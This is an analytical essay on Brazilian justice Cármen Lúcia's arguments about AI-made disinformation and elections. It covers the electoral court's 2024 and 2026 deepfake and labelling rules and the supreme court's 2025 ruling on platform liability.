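# Cármen Lúcia on artificial intelligence, disinformation and democracy

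## Who is Cármen Lúcia, and which AI rules stood behind her words?

Cármen Lúcia Antunes Rocha, born in 1954, is a justice of Brazil's highest court, and until May 2026 she also presided over the court that runs the country's elections. Her best-known argument about artificial intelligence is that lies fabricated with technology can capture voters' free will, and that the authorities should act early to identify manipulation without violating freedom of expression. *TSE Warns of AI Disinformation, Moves to Set 2026 Election Rules*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, summarized her position this way ahead of a public consultation in February 2026. Two years earlier, she had drafted the electoral court's rules on AI in campaigns.

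### Two courts, one justice

The Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, STF) decides constitutional questions. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) organises elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges the disputes that follow. Three of the TSE's seven members are STF justices, two come from the Superior Court of Justice, and two are lawyers whom the president of the republic appoints (IstoÉ, *Dias Toffoli assume TSE e promete soberania do voto eleitoral*, 2026). The STF justices serve two-year terms on the TSE, renewable once, and keep their STF seats during that time. The TSE presidency rotates among them, so Itabira Online (2024) could call Cármen Lúcia's election to the post on 7 May 2024 a customary formality.

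She joined the STF in June 2006 and was the first woman to lead the TSE, in 2012 and 2013, according to Congresso em Foco's *Cármen Lúcia assume presidência do TSE no lugar de Alexandre de Moraes*. Her second presidency began on 3 June 2024. That July, *Única mulher na Suprema Corte brasileira, Cármen Lúcia completa 18 anos*, in the legal magazine Justiça & Cidadania (2024), described her as about to lead the "first AI election", the municipal vote that October.

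Her term would have run to 3 June 2026, but she left early, saying that her successor would otherwise have little more than 100 days before the general election of 4 October. Correio Braziliense (2026) quoted her as wanting "balance and calm" for the people who would run it. On 14 April, the TSE elected Kassio Nunes Marques to succeed her, with André Mendonça as his deputy. Former president Jair Bolsonaro appointed both men to the STF (The Rio Times, 2026). Nunes Marques took over on 12 May, the date Azedo (2026) had given for the ceremony in *Nunes Marques convida Bolsonaro e Collor para posse*.

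She did not stay on the TSE afterwards. The court's list *Justices*, as of 20 May 2026, includes her neither among the full members nor among the substitutes, and it shows one of the three STF seats vacant. Dias Toffoli filled that seat on 9 June. IstoÉ wrote then that she had completed her two years in charge, but she was about three weeks short. She remains on the STF, where the justices hear many of their cases in two panels. The First Panel elected her as its president from 30 September 2026, Sputnik Brasil reported in *Cármen Lúcia é eleita presidente da 1ª Turma do STF* (2026).

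A speech by a president of the TSE carries more weight than a typical judge's speech. The president has only one vote in seven, but chooses which colleague drafts the election rules, and the court can adopt a binding rule in response to a concern within weeks. The court can also order platforms to take posts down, cancel a candidate's registration, or remove a winner from office. Brazil's elections law allows the TSE to issue rules only until 5 March of an election year and after a public hearing, and those rules cannot restrict rights or set penalties different from those in the statute.

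### How she drafted the 2024 rules

In 2023 Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the TSE, made Cármen Lúcia rapporteur for the municipal elections, the judge who prepares a text and argues for it before the bench. She was vice-president at the time, and the TSE's official notice of the hearings, *Audiência pública* (2023), gives her that title. She chaired the hearings on 23, 24 and 25 January 2024, the last of which covered campaign advertising. Band Amazonas' *Combate à violência política de gênero será prioridade nas Eleições 2024* (2024), an account of the opening day, does not quote her and focuses on the deputy electoral prosecutor-general, who wanted priority given to combating violence against women in politics.

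The draft that went to the hearing would have required a label on campaign material fabricated or altered with any digital technology, and would have tied a missing label to a criminal provision of the Electoral Code. The TSE's *Instruções aplicáveis às Eleições 2024. Análise de Contribuições* lists each proposal with Cármen Lúcia's answer. She accepted a version that limited the labeling duty to multimedia content made with AI, and partly accepted a proposal to require immediate removal of content that violated it. She rejected proposals to require independent audits of the AI systems that campaigns use and to ban all digital fabrication beyond improvements in picture and sound quality.

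Across all the advertising rules, she accepted 58 suggestions in full and 96 in part, and set aside 243, according to her written vote, which the TSE (2024) published with the resolution. She noted that some of the 243 repeated what the draft already contained.

The bench approved the text on 27 February 2024. The only dissent was partial and did not concern AI. Floriano de Azevedo Marques objected to a ban on buying a rival's name as a search keyword. Her slides for the session, the TSE's *Instruções para as Eleições 2024* (2024), call the deepfake rule a *vedação absoluta*, an absolute ban, and she used the same phrase in her vote. She wrote that the new obligations on platforms were indispensable for companies to meet their "duty of care" and their "social function". The written vote contains little further argument. It is mostly a list of changes and gives no reason for banning deepfakes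 rather than labelling them. She gave her reasons in her speeches.

### What the 2024 rules require

The rules are in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), which amended the court's standing resolution on election advertising. They define synthetic content broadly as an image, video, audio, text or virtual object that digital technology, including AI, has generated or significantly modified.

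Article 9-C contains the prohibitions. Its opening paragraph forbids campaign advertising that uses fabricated or manipulated content to spread facts that are notoriously untrue or out of context, where this could damage the balance of the contest or the integrity of the election. The next paragraph, the deepfake ban, is much stricter. It forbids the use of synthetic audio, video or a combination of the two, digitally generated or manipulated "to create, replace or alter" the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person (*pessoa viva, falecida ou fictícia*), whether to harm a candidacy or to help one. The ban applies even with authorisation (*ainda que mediante autorização*), and no one has to show that the content is false or that it could affect the result.

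Article 9-B requires campaigns to label other AI-made material with a prominent, accessible notice stating that the content is fabricated or manipulated and which technology they used. Audio must begin with the notice. A still image needs a watermark and a mention in its audio description, a video needs both the opening notice and the watermark, and printed matter needs a notice on every page or side. The rule exempts touch-ups to picture or sound quality, logos and similar graphics, and the common montage in which a candidate and supporters seem to pose for one photograph.

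A campaign may also use a chatbot or an avatar to talk to voters if it makes the same disclosure, but the software may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. If a campaign breaks the labelling or chatbot rules, the platform must remove the content or shut off the service, on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

Article 9-E goes further and makes platforms jointly liable, in civil and administrative law, if during the election period they fail to take down certain content and accounts at once. The list covers

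- anti-democratic acts that the Criminal Code defines as offences,
- notoriously false claims that strike at the integrity of the election, including the voting and the count,
- grave threats against electoral staff or court buildings,
- hate speech,
- fabricated or manipulated content that lacks the required label.

By contrast, under Article 19 of Brazil's general internet law of 2014, a platform was at the time liable for a user's post only after disobeying a court order. The STF narrowed that article in 2025. The resolution also requires platforms to improve their recommendation systems and assess their own effect on the election. Local electoral judges must follow the TSE's collective decisions on identical or substantially similar posts about the electoral process, and the deadlines for removing such posts can be shorter than 24 hours.

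If a candidate breaches either prohibition in article 9-C, it counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and the candidate loses the registration or, after the election, the office. The candidate may also be fined, or investigated under the Electoral Code's provision against producing, offering or selling untrue videos about parties or candidates. Because the TSE may not invent penalties, the resolution classifies deepfakes under offences that election law already punished. It is debatable whether every deepfake, however few people heard it, can fairly count as an abuse of power, and the wording leaves little room to distinguish by severity.

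If a rival's campaign in a mayoral race clones a candidate's voice and circulates a clip in which she seems to promise to close a hospital, the ban applies because the audio is synthetic and imitates a living person to harm a candidacy. It applies even if a notice at the start says that AI made the clip. The candidate would also break the rule if she cloned her own voice to send each neighbourhood a personal greeting, even though she consented and nothing in the greeting is false. Under the rule as written, doing so would put her candidacy at risk.

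Now her designer uses an image generator to make a sunny view of the city and prints it behind her on a poster. Her photograph is real, and the background shows nobody's face. The poster is lawful if it carries a notice naming the technology, and otherwise it has to come down. If the picture shows a new clinic that was never built and the campaign presents it as real, the poster may count as fabricating facts, and a label alone no longer decides whether it is lawful.

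### The dispute over the definition

Articles 9-B and 9-C use nearly the same verbs. Article 9-B requires a label on AI content that creates, replaces or overlays images or sounds. Article 9-C covers synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice, and its use may end a candidacy. The definition of a deepfake therefore matters a great deal.

Three members of the Brazilian Academy of Electoral and Political Law (ABRADEP) took this up in a paper hosted by the legal news site Migalhas. The older technique puts another face or voice on an existing recording, while generative AI can produce a comparable scene without one. The three argue that the two are being confused now that their results look alike, and that judges may treat similar cases differently. They propose redrafting the resolution with a more exhaustive list of the conduct it targets.

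The objection is a good one, though it may make the text seem more backward than it is. "Generated" and "create" both cover content made from scratch. The problem is the bracketed term at the end of the clause, "(deep fake)". If it only names what is prohibited, the ban covers any AI video with a person in it that a campaign uses for advantage, even one with invented passers-by in a street scene, since fictitious people count. If it limits the clause to deepfakes in the technical sense, a wholly generated video of a real opponent could fall under the labelling rules instead, which would be absurd. To avoid both results, a judge has to supply a test that the resolution lacks, such as whether viewers would think the person was real.

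Still, there is a case for drafting broadly. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* (2024), a technical note on deepfakes in that year's elections, observed that popular generative tools had increased the risk of disinformation both during campaigns and in the months before them. A definition tied to one technique would have quickly become outdated and been easy for campaigns to evade.

### What the 2026 rules kept and changed

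As president of the TSE, Cármen Lúcia appointed her vice-president, Nunes Marques, in December 2025 to draft the rules for the October 2026 general elections. He held a public hearing on 4 February 2026 and received 326 contributions on advertising, which he answered in a 232-page table, the TSE's *Contribuições SRE*. The court unanimously adopted the rules on 2 March as the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026).

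The new resolution kept article 9-C word for word, including the deepfake ban, its penalties and the disputed brackets. It also kept the labelling duty, but extended it to AI "or equivalent technology", which partly reverses the 2024 text's narrowing of the duty to AI.

The most visible addition is a blackout from 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it. During that period, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if it is correctly labelled. The older clause already banned synthetic audio and video of candidates for campaign purposes, so the blackout presumably mainly affects content that clause doesn't cover, such as labelled still pictures.

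Nunes Marques also set rules for companies that make chatbots. Providers of AI systems may not rank or recommend candidates, express a preference or advise anyone how to vote, even when the user asks. They may not produce sexual images of candidates, or advertising that amounts to political violence against women. The 2026 rules also expanded the list of content that platforms must remove immediately. The 2024 list included fabricated content only if its label was missing or wrong. Read literally, it left out correctly labelled deepfakes, even though campaigns were banned from using them. The 2026 list adds anything the resolution prohibits, and platforms must also remove copies of posts that a court has already ordered taken down, as soon as they know of the decision.

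Another new article allows a judge, giving reasons, to shift the burden of proof to the other side when digital manipulation is too hard for the complainant to demonstrate. The other side must then show how and at which stages of production they used AI, and that the information is true. This makes sense against a well-funded campaign that holds its own production files, but it is harsher on a volunteer who forwarded a clip. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression organisation unrelated to the internet law clause of the same name, has reservations about the resolution that include the shifted burden, the 72-hour blackout and how the platform rules fit with the STF's earlier decision on liability.

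When he presented the text, Nunes Marques praised the "solid" rules of the previous cycle, which Cármen Lúcia had overseen, but his tone differed from hers. He told the bench that his changes were not a package of measures to threaten and punish the people competing for votes, and he spoke warmly of campaigning in the "real world", out of reach of algorithms. Cármen Lúcia speaks only a few lines in the transcript. She thanked him, said the members already knew the proposal in detail, asked whether anyone disagreed and, when nobody did, proclaimed the result.

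## What does she say AI and lies do to voters and to democracy?

Cármen Lúcia argues that digital technology lets people make a lie believable and spread it quickly. In her view, voters who encounter the lie have no real chance to check it, so they base their decision on something false and their choice is no longer free. She concludes that an election made up of such choices is not democratic. The parts of this argument come from speeches and writings between June 2024 and July 2026, the earliest of which barely mention AI.

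### The inauguration speech of June 2024

When she took over the TSE on 3 June 2024, she talked mainly about lies on social networks. Ana Paula Marques (2024), in *Fake news*, a report for the newspaper Correio da Manhã, quoted her as saying that such lies feed an industry, enrich those responsible and hinder the full exercise of freedoms. She called lies spread digitally a *desaforo*, an insolent affront, to democracies and "an instrument of cowards and selfish people". The state news agency Agência Brasil, whose report Brasil de Fato republished, gave the phrase as *desaforo tirânico*, a tyrannical affront.

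She also said that the "algorithm of hate" sits at everyone's table. Agência Brasil quotes her as calling it *visível e presente* (visible and present), but Folha's English-language report, *Justice Cármen Lúcia Assumes Brazilian Electoral Court, Promises to Combat Lies* (2024), has "invisible and present". "Invisible" makes better sense, because people don't see the ranking system and "visible and present" is nearly redundant. She added that lies stir up hatred and violence, which then reproduce. She promised that the electoral courts would show courage, and adapted a line from the jurist Rui Barbosa to say that there is no salvation for cowardly judges.

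She does not mention artificial intelligence or deepfakes in any of these three reports. AI appears only in a background sentence in which Ana Paula Marques explains the 2024 rules. This is a little surprising, because she had drafted an absolute ban on deepfakes a few months earlier. An editorial in Correio Braziliense (2024) two days later summed up her promise as a fight against *a mentira digital*, the digital lie, which fairly describes her target that evening.

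"Against the virus of lying there is an effective remedy", she said, and named it as *a liberdade de informação séria e responsável*, the freedom of serious and responsible information. She may have meant that a free press drives out lies, or that only serious and responsible information deserves the freedom, in which case someone has to decide what counts as serious. Her foreword to the TSE's handbook for journalists, *Como funciona o TSE para os jornalistas*, supports the first reading. In it she wrote that judges keep the election lawful, while journalists answer for the truth of the facts on which citizens base their choices. She also invited the press to criticise the courts.

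The TSE had already tried this remedy on a large scale in the 2020 elections, with a programme built around countering disinformation with information and meant to control content only in exceptional cases. According to the TSE's plan for the 2024 elections, *Programa Permanente de Enfrentamento à Desinformação do Tribunal Superior Eleitoral* (2024), nine fact-checking organisations produced 274 articles in 2020, the court's page of corrections drew more than 13 million views, and its WhatsApp chatbot exchanged almost 20 million messages. These figures measure the programme's reach, but not whether it changed the minds of people who had believed a lie.

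### How AI entered the argument

Her foreword to the handbook also gives the most connected version of her argument. She wrote that verbal and digital lies were appearing in volumes never seen before, and that some people mislead others about facts and persons for private gain. She said this contaminates reality, harms freedom and puts democracy at risk. In her account, digital lies distort facts and "divert choices" (*desviam escolhas*), to the detriment of free thinking, voting and taking part in politics. She made this argument before she emphasized AI. In the handbook, the magazine publishers' association, Aner, raises AI instead, in a separate foreword that describes the technology as both a blessing and a threat.

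By February 2026 her language was stronger. In the Particle.news summary, the lies *capture* the voter's free will, which means that someone else controls it. A voter whose choice is only diverted still makes that choice, though on bad information.

In June she gave a reason for her call on the authorities to act early. Bahia Notícias' *Inteligência Artificial ameaça liberdade do voto e impõe desafios inéditos*, drawing on the newspaper O Globo, quoted her as saying that by the time the person affected learns of the content and reports it, "it has already spread". This is a strong practical point, because a court normally waits for a complaint before it acts, and a clip can do its damage in an afternoon, before even a fast court issues an order. But the earlier the authorities act, the less they know about who made a post, whether it is satire and whether it is false. That makes it harder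 to respect freedom of expression, which she herself set as a condition.

Part of her answer to the problem of speed was the TSE's centre for countering disinformation, whose specialists monitor these technologies. The court launched the centre in 2024 to connect itself with the regional electoral courts, other public bodies and the platforms.

### The five Vs and one fake video

Cármen Lúcia made her fullest case about AI on 9 June 2026, four weeks after she left the TSE presidency, when she spoke remotely at the opening of the sixth Brazilian Internet Congress in Brasília. Mac Cord (2026), in *Cármen Lúcia alerta que IA e desinformação sufocam a liberdade de escolha*, reported that she described the electoral courts as fighting a "war of the five Vs": volume, variety, velocity, virality and verisimilitude. The first three are old terms from data management for what makes large datasets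 hard to handle, while the last two concern lies more directly.

Suppose that ten days before an election someone makes a forty-second video in which a candidate for governor appears to tell donors that she will end free school buses, which she never said.

*Volume* is the immense quantity of data. The maker can produce thirty versions in an afternoon, with different rooms and wording, and fact-checkers must find each one among everything else that appeared that day.

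*Variety* covers formats and origins. The same false promise appears as a voice message in a parents' WhatsApp group, as a captioned screenshot and as an article on an invented news site. A father who comes across all three may think three sources confirm it.

*Velocity* is the speed of travel. The clip reaches several towns before the candidate's staff hear of it. *Virality* is the capacity to contaminate and replicate. Worried parents forward the clip to their own groups, and deleting the original then does little because hundreds of copies are on private phones.

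The last V is *verisimilitude*, an imitation of face, voice and format so faithful that viewers have little reason to doubt it.

Of the five, AI adds the most to verisimilitude. By making content easier to generate, it also increases volume and variety. But false text messages were already fast and contagious in 2018, when disinformation rose in a way without precedent in Brazil's electoral history, according to the TSE's 2024 plan. Cármen Lúcia made a similar distinction at the congress. She recalled that in 2022 the court had worried mainly about social networks and false claims about the voting machines, whereas AI posed a new kind of challenge and required new answers.

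Cármen Lúcia said the new element is that AI can create situations that are *verossímeis, mas não são verdadeiras* (plausible but not true). Plausible lies have always been part of politics, but a recording is now weaker evidence than it used to be. If a neighbour had claimed in 2010 that a candidate wanted to end the school buses, a sceptical parent could have asked for the recording, and the lack of one would have counted against the claim. Today the neighbour could have a fake recording to show. A candidate who really was recorded can also call the recording fake, and voters who have learned to distrust video may believe the denial. The press accounts of her speech do not discuss this second problem.

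In Mac Cord's paraphrase, she said the five Vs together take away citizens' capacity to think critically and with some distance, so that misuse of digital tools leaves civic freedoms *algemadas* (handcuffed). That conclusion goes further than the five Vs, which describe a piece of content and how it moves through a network, not the person watching it. Parents who admire the candidate may dismiss the school-bus video at once, and those who loathe her already oppose her without it. The video probably matters most to people in between who care about the buses and know little else about her. Those people may be enough to decide a close race, but that is a much smaller claim than saying citizens in general lose their capacity to think critically.

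Her emphasis changed considerably between 2024 and 2026, though her conclusion about freedom hardly did. In 2024 she focused on the liars, their cowardice and their profits, and trusted good information to beat them. By 2026 her focus was on what the technology can do. The point about speed casts some doubt on her earlier trust in good information, since a correction usually arrives later than the lie.

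### Is a deceived voter an unfree one?

Several steps in her argument are factual claims, and some are more certain than others. AI tools can certainly produce convincing imitations of a real person. Whether voters have lost the chance to check what they see depends on the voter and on how close the election is. Someone who receives the school-bus video ten days before the vote will probably hear the candidate's denial. If the video arrives the night before, the denial has only hours to reach them. The 72-hour blackout in the 2026 rules suits this difference in timing well.

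A lie can deprive a voter of a choice only if it changes her vote or keeps her at home. In the handbook, Cármen Lúcia simply asserted that digital lies divert choices. The TSE's 2024 plan makes a weaker claim. It lists harms that campaigns of disinformation and hatred *can* cause, including damage to citizens' ability to make *decisões conscientes* (conscious or informed decisions). How often this happens is difficult to measure, partly because the ballot is secret.

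The rest of her argument rests on principle. Under Article 1 of Brazil's Constitution, all power comes from the people, who exercise it through elected representatives or directly. Article 14 makes the vote direct, secret and equal in value for everyone. One can reasonably infer that the people must do the choosing themselves, but neither article settles whether a person who chooses based on false information has really made a choice.

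Private law gives her some support. Brazil's Civil Code treats deceit, like coercion, as a defect in consent. If a buyer tricks a woman into selling her house, she can have the sale annulled even though nobody forced her to sign. By analogy, a mother who votes against the candidate because of the school-bus video has served the purpose of whoever made it. But under Article 145 of the Code, deceit makes a contract voidable only if it caused the contract. A judge can examine whether the woman would have sold anyway, but no judge can ask a voter whether she would have voted the same way without the video.

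One objection is that people have always voted on false beliefs, whether from rumours, candidates' promises or their own wishful thinking. If every false belief made a choice unfree, no country would ever have held a free election. To answer this, she needs to base her argument on deception, where someone else plants the belief on purpose and in a form designed to survive checking. That distinguishes a forged recording from an honest mistake, but less clearly from a misleading campaign advertisement, which also plants beliefs on purpose and which most democracies tolerate.

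"Handcuffed" and "captured" therefore seem too strong. People in handcuffs know they are not free, while a deceived voter does what she wants but would want something else if she knew more. The court plan's phrase about conscious decisions describes her situation better, and it is enough to justify a ban on forged recordings. A court can forbid forging a candidate's voice because the forgery wrongs both the candidate and the listeners, without first showing that anyone lost her free will.

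The weakest step in Cármen Lúcia's argument is the one from deceived voters to an undemocratic election. Some people believe a lie in every election without democracy ending, and she does not say how much deception would make an election undemocratic. Under Brazilian electoral law, judges who consider removing a winner for abuse must weigh how grave the circumstances were in each case. That test is workable for a single race, but it does not establish when a country's politics as a whole has stopped being democratic.

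### Women who stand for office

At the June 2026 congress, she also described disinformation against women candidates as "cruel, sexist and demoralising". She said the people behind it attack a woman's honour and private life as a strategy to keep women out of politics.

This was a long-standing concern. At her inauguration in 2024, the outgoing president, Alexandre de Moraes, praised her work against fraud on the gender quota, Ana Paula Marques reported. The quota requires parties to reserve at least 30 per cent of their candidacies for each sex, but some get round it by registering women who never campaign. Her tone had been gentler in her Women's Day address that March, *Discurso da Ministra Cármen Lúcia na Sessão Solene* (2024). She declined to speak of fights, wars or women warriors, and talked about the right to equality of women and men who want to work and enjoy themselves together.

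Her claim about women holds even where the argument about free choice has problems, because it does not depend on deceiving anyone. A fabricated sexual image of a council candidate can humiliate her, frighten her family and persuade her not to run again, even if every voter knows it is fake. If she doesn't run, voters lose an option. Labeling the image as AI-made would not help her much either, which is a good reason for the 2026 rules to forbid AI providers from producing such images.

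The claim includes two factual points, that the attacks are a deliberate strategy and that women leave politics because of them. Both need evidence, and Mac Cord's article has no figures on either. The attacks seem likely to be deliberate in at least some campaigns. To judge whether they drive women out, one would want to know how many women withdrew or never stood, and what reasons they gave.

### The voting machines

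Lies about the voting machines do a different kind of harm. A voter who thinks the machines are rigged can still make up his own mind about the candidates, but he may stay at home or refuse to accept the result. The TSE's programme against disinformation concentrates on this danger. It covers falsehoods about the electoral courts, the machines and the voting process, but not falsehoods about candidates and parties unless they threaten the integrity or credibility of the election. It probably wouldn't cover the school-bus video, so the candidate would have to rely on the advertising rules.

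Cármen Lúcia has consistently defended Brazil's electronic voting machines. In her inauguration speech she said that the country had more than 570,000 of them and promised a secure, transparent and calm election. In July 2026, less than three months before the general election, she called new doubts about the machines *mais um resmungo* (one more grumble). She noted that she had twice been president of the TSE and declared her "absolute certainty" that the process was secure, sound and transparent, according to InfoMoney's *'Mais um resmungo', diz Cármen Lúcia sobre novos questionamentos às urnas eletrônicas* (2026), a story from the newspaper group Estadão. Days later, Imirante's *Cármen Lúcia defende democracia e urnas eletrônicas* (2026), based on the news site g1, reported that she described the machines as reliable and auditable.

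Her better argument is that the voting machine is auditable. Her certainty is informed, but a person who distrusts the court has no reason to accept its former president's word, and calling his doubt a grumble is unlikely to persuade him. An audit gives him something to examine. The TSE's handbook lists the main opportunities: the court opens the source code for inspection, holds a public security test of the machine, and digitally signs and seals the systems at a ceremony.

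At the June congress she also said that 94 per cent of Brazilians had once trusted the electoral system, and that targeted campaigns had since set out to discredit it. Mac Cord's report does not name the survey or the year, or make clear whether people were asked about the machines, the courts or elections in general. The figure therefore suggests only that trust used to be high. Blaming a decline on those campaigns would require answers to the same question over many years, and a way to separate the effect of the lies from that of political polarisation or general distrust of institutions.

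Her defence of the vote count is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of her argument about voters. If an election built on deceived choices is not democratic, a losing candidate can contest the result by pointing to a few widely shared fakes, without accusing the voting machines. She could avoid this problem by saying that lies damage an election without invalidating it, which is a more plausible view anyway.

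She sounded closer to that view at the Paraty literary festival on 23 July 2026, six weeks after she had described citizens' freedoms as handcuffed. She was launching *Pela mão do povo*, a history of democracy and voting in Brazil that she wrote with the political scientist Heloisa Starling. Jornal de Brasília's *Cármen Lúcia afirma que a democracia depende do povo* (2026) reported that she defended the voting machines there too, but her main theme was what citizens can do. Diário da Região's *Democracia está nas mãos do povo, não em palácios, diz Cármen Lúcia* (2026) quoted her as saying that democracy "is in our hands", and not in palaces or offices. She told the audience that election day was not the only day on which they were sovereign, because they could do something every day.

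## What does she ask of online platforms, and is it censorship?

On 25 June 2025, Cármen Lúcia voted in the STF to make online platforms answer for more of what their users post. In her vote she spoke of *213 milhões de pequenos tiranos soberanos*, 213 million little sovereign tyrants, which is roughly the population of Brazil. She used "sovereign" more kindly a year later in Paraty, when she told her audience that they were sovereign every day. She also said in the 2025 vote that censorship is forbidden, but her critics think the ruling she supported brings it back by making companies do the censoring.

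### Article 19 and the two cases against it

Until 2025, Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, protected platforms from paying damages for users' posts unless they disobeyed a court order. The main exception, in Article 21, covered intimate images published without consent. Platforms had to act on these once the victim complained, even without a court order, as Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Big Tech, the Supreme Court and Brazil's New Era of Civil Liability* explains.

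Congress wrote into the article that its purpose was to ensure freedom of expression and prevent censorship. A company earns almost nothing from any single post, so if it might have to pay damages over one, it will delete any post it is unsure about. Cortez and Pilati, in *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987*, a 2026 paper that defends the STF's decision, describe the rule as a deliberate compromise. American law, the usual reference at the time, gave platforms much broader immunity.

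Two disputes brought the article before the STF. The first began in 2009 on Orkut, a social network that Google owned, where someone set up a community to mock a schoolteacher as "ugly" and "unbearable". Google refused to delete it, she sued, and a court ordered the company to remove the community and pay her R$10,000. In the second, someone opened a Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account there and used it to insult others. The victim reported the profile through Facebook's reporting tool, without success. A small-claims court ordered Facebook to remove the profile but refused damages. The victim won damages on appeal, on the ground that Facebook should have acted on the report. According to the STF's summary, *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), both companies went to the STF and pointed out that they had obeyed the court order.

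Neither case involved AI or an election. In both, a victim complained to the company and got nowhere until a judge stepped in.

Meanwhile, Congress failed to update the law. A 2020 bill on disinformation passed the Senate but stalled in the lower house, under what Cortez and Pilati call systematic pressure from the technology companies. They also explain why the 2014 compromise no longer worked well. Judges cannot act in time against a post that goes viral, an argument about speed that Cármen Lúcia later made about AI. Many victims lack the means to sue, and platforms now actively shape what people see through recommendation systems and paid promotion.

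### Her vote and the little tyrants

Her vote did not decide the case, since the count already stood at seven to one against Article 19 by 12 June. Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime*, a law firm's account of how each justice voted, briefly summarizes her reasons. She said the digital world had changed greatly since 2014, and that social networks now concentrate power over the circulation of information through algorithms the public cannot inspect. She wanted the law to hold the networks responsible, as it does in other situations of damage and risk.

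The point about algorithms, which recalls the "algorithm of hate" in her 2024 inauguration speech, only loosely supports making platforms liable for what users write. If nobody outside a company knows why a post reached two million people, the obvious response is to make the company explain its ranking. Liability encourages that only indirectly, and the annual reports that the ruling requires cover complaints, advertisements and paid promotion, not ranking.

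Her comparison with other risks is better. A toymaker who learns that a toy is dangerous must withdraw it without waiting for a court order. But a platform that removes a lawful post silences someone else, while a toymaker who withdraws a safe toy mostly loses money.

The remark about tyrants comes from Niero's (2025) *Dissidentes, gatos e tiranos na ágora digital*, a critical column in the business newspaper Valor Econômico. He quotes her as saying that censorship is forbidden "constitutionally, ethically, morally and even spiritually". In his account, she then justified the court's decision by pointing to the 213 million little sovereign tyrants in Brazil's digital *agora*, or public square. She added, *Soberano é o Brasil, soberano é o direito brasileiro* (Brazil is sovereign, Brazilian law is sovereign), and ended by asking for a life together with *um pingo de sossego*, a drop of peace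 and quiet.

On its own, the phrase sounds like contempt for the public, and the number adds to that impression. Instagram had 140.7 million users in Brazil that February, according to the figure Niero cites, so Cármen Lúcia was evidently counting everyone. Her sentence about Brazilian law makes it more likely that she meant something milder, that anyone who obeys only his own will is acting like a petty tyrant, online or offline, and that the law stands above all such people.

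Even so, the remark is a poor argument for the ruling, because Article 19 protected companies, and the little tyrants were always liable for what they posted. For the remark to support the ruling, she would have to add that nobody can sue millions of users, many of them anonymous, while a few companies can reach them all. That is a reasonable argument, but neither Niero nor Machado Meyer reports her making it.

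### What the court decided

On 26 June the STF declared Article 19 partially unconstitutional by eight votes to three. It replaced the single rule with a *tese*, a statement of law in fourteen points that binds the lower courts until Congress legislates. A platform is liable only if it was at fault, and the test for fault varies with the content.

| Content or service | When the platform is liable |
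|---|---|
| Crimes against honour (slander, defamation, insult) | It disobeyed a court order |
| E-mail, closed online meetings, private messages between people | It disobeyed a court order |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts; accounts reported as fake | It received a complaint and left the content up |
| Paid advertisements and promoted posts; networks of bots | The court presumes liability, even without a complaint, unless the platform proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
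| Certain grave crimes | It failed systemically to prevent or remove such content |
| Matters under election law | The electoral statutes and the TSE's rules apply instead |

The justices kept the court-order requirement for crimes against honour to protect criticism, however unwelcome. But once a court has found a post offensive, all social networks must remove identical copies after a simple notice.

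Platforms have what the STF calls a duty of care for a closed list of grave crimes: terrorism, incitement to suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women because of their sex, sexual and other serious crimes against children and vulnerable people, human trafficking, and anti-democratic acts that the Criminal Code defines as offences. A single post does not amount to systemic failure, and the complaint rule applies to it. Disinformation and deepfakes are not on the list. A false claim that someone has rigged the voting machines would trigger the duty of care only if it formed part of one of the listed crimes.

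Suppose the forged video about the school buses had appeared a year before any election. If the candidate complained that someone had faked her face and voice, the platform would probably have to remove it or risk paying damages. If the platform's lawyers saw the video purely as defamation, they could wait for a judge to order its removal. If the maker had paid to promote it, she would not need to complain. But the old rule would still cover the copies that parents forwarded to one another in private messages, which may matter most.

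During the campaign, the TSE's rules would take over. Since 2024 those rules had been stricter on platforms than Article 19, so a court's resolution was in tension with an act of Congress. The exception for election rules largely removes that tension in favour of the resolution, and may be the ruling's most important clause for elections.

Nunes Marques dissented in the STF because he thought Congress should create direct liability, as Richter reported in *Court* (2025). Yet eight months later, as rapporteur at the TSE, he expanded the list of election content that platforms must remove immediately.

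Appeals left the general rules unsettled for another year. The STF issued its final ruling on 17 June 2026 and confirmed the wider liability, Agência Brasil reported in *Brazil* (2026). An undated Itabira Online report that seems to describe the final text mentions the physical and mental integrity of minors and a duty on companies to keep legal representatives in Brazil. The 2025 text already included that duty.

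### Agreements with the companies, and an order against one

As president of the TSE, Cármen Lúcia also tried persuasion. The court made agreements with the platforms for the 2024 elections, and in 2025 she said publicly that social networks must not disrupt elections. Cooperation can be more useful than liability, because a company may answer the court's messages within the hour instead of paying damages three years later, but it can also stop cooperating.

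By the end of August 2024, X, formerly Twitter, had no legal representative in Brazil and was defying court orders. Alexandre de Moraes suspended it throughout the country, and Cármen Lúcia voted to uphold the suspension. Brasil de Fato quoted her as saying that one does not build a democratic state under the rule of law with *bravatas* (bravado), but with laws that people respect.

As a reply to the company, this is hard to fault, because a business that sells a service in Brazil has to obey Brazilian courts or appeal their decisions. But the suspension also cut off users who had broken no law, and the quotation does not address them. Luiz Fux came closer to addressing them. He accepted the suspension but objected to indiscriminately imposing a R$50,000 fine on people who had taken no part in the case and used a VPN to get around the block.

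### Who decides which posts are unlawful?

André Mendonça, the first of the three dissenters, wanted to keep all of Article 19. In Machado Meyer's account, he argued that freedom of expression has a preferred position among rights, and that judges, not platforms, should settle conflicts between it and other rights. He wanted removal orders to give specific reasons that the platform could read and challenge. He considered it unconstitutional to suspend a whole profile unless it was provably false, automated or devoted to serious crime. Niero adds that he spoke of the citizen's right to distrust institutions. That right protects people who doubted the voting machines, whose questions Cármen Lúcia later called a grumble.

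Edson Fachin, who also dissented, called a court order the "only constitutionally adequate" way to require removal, and said that regulation should preferably come from outside the judiciary. His vote makes the objection harder to dismiss as partisan. Bolsonaro appointed the other two dissenters but not Fachin, who in 2020 wrote the leading opinion upholding the STF's much-criticised inquiry into fake news.

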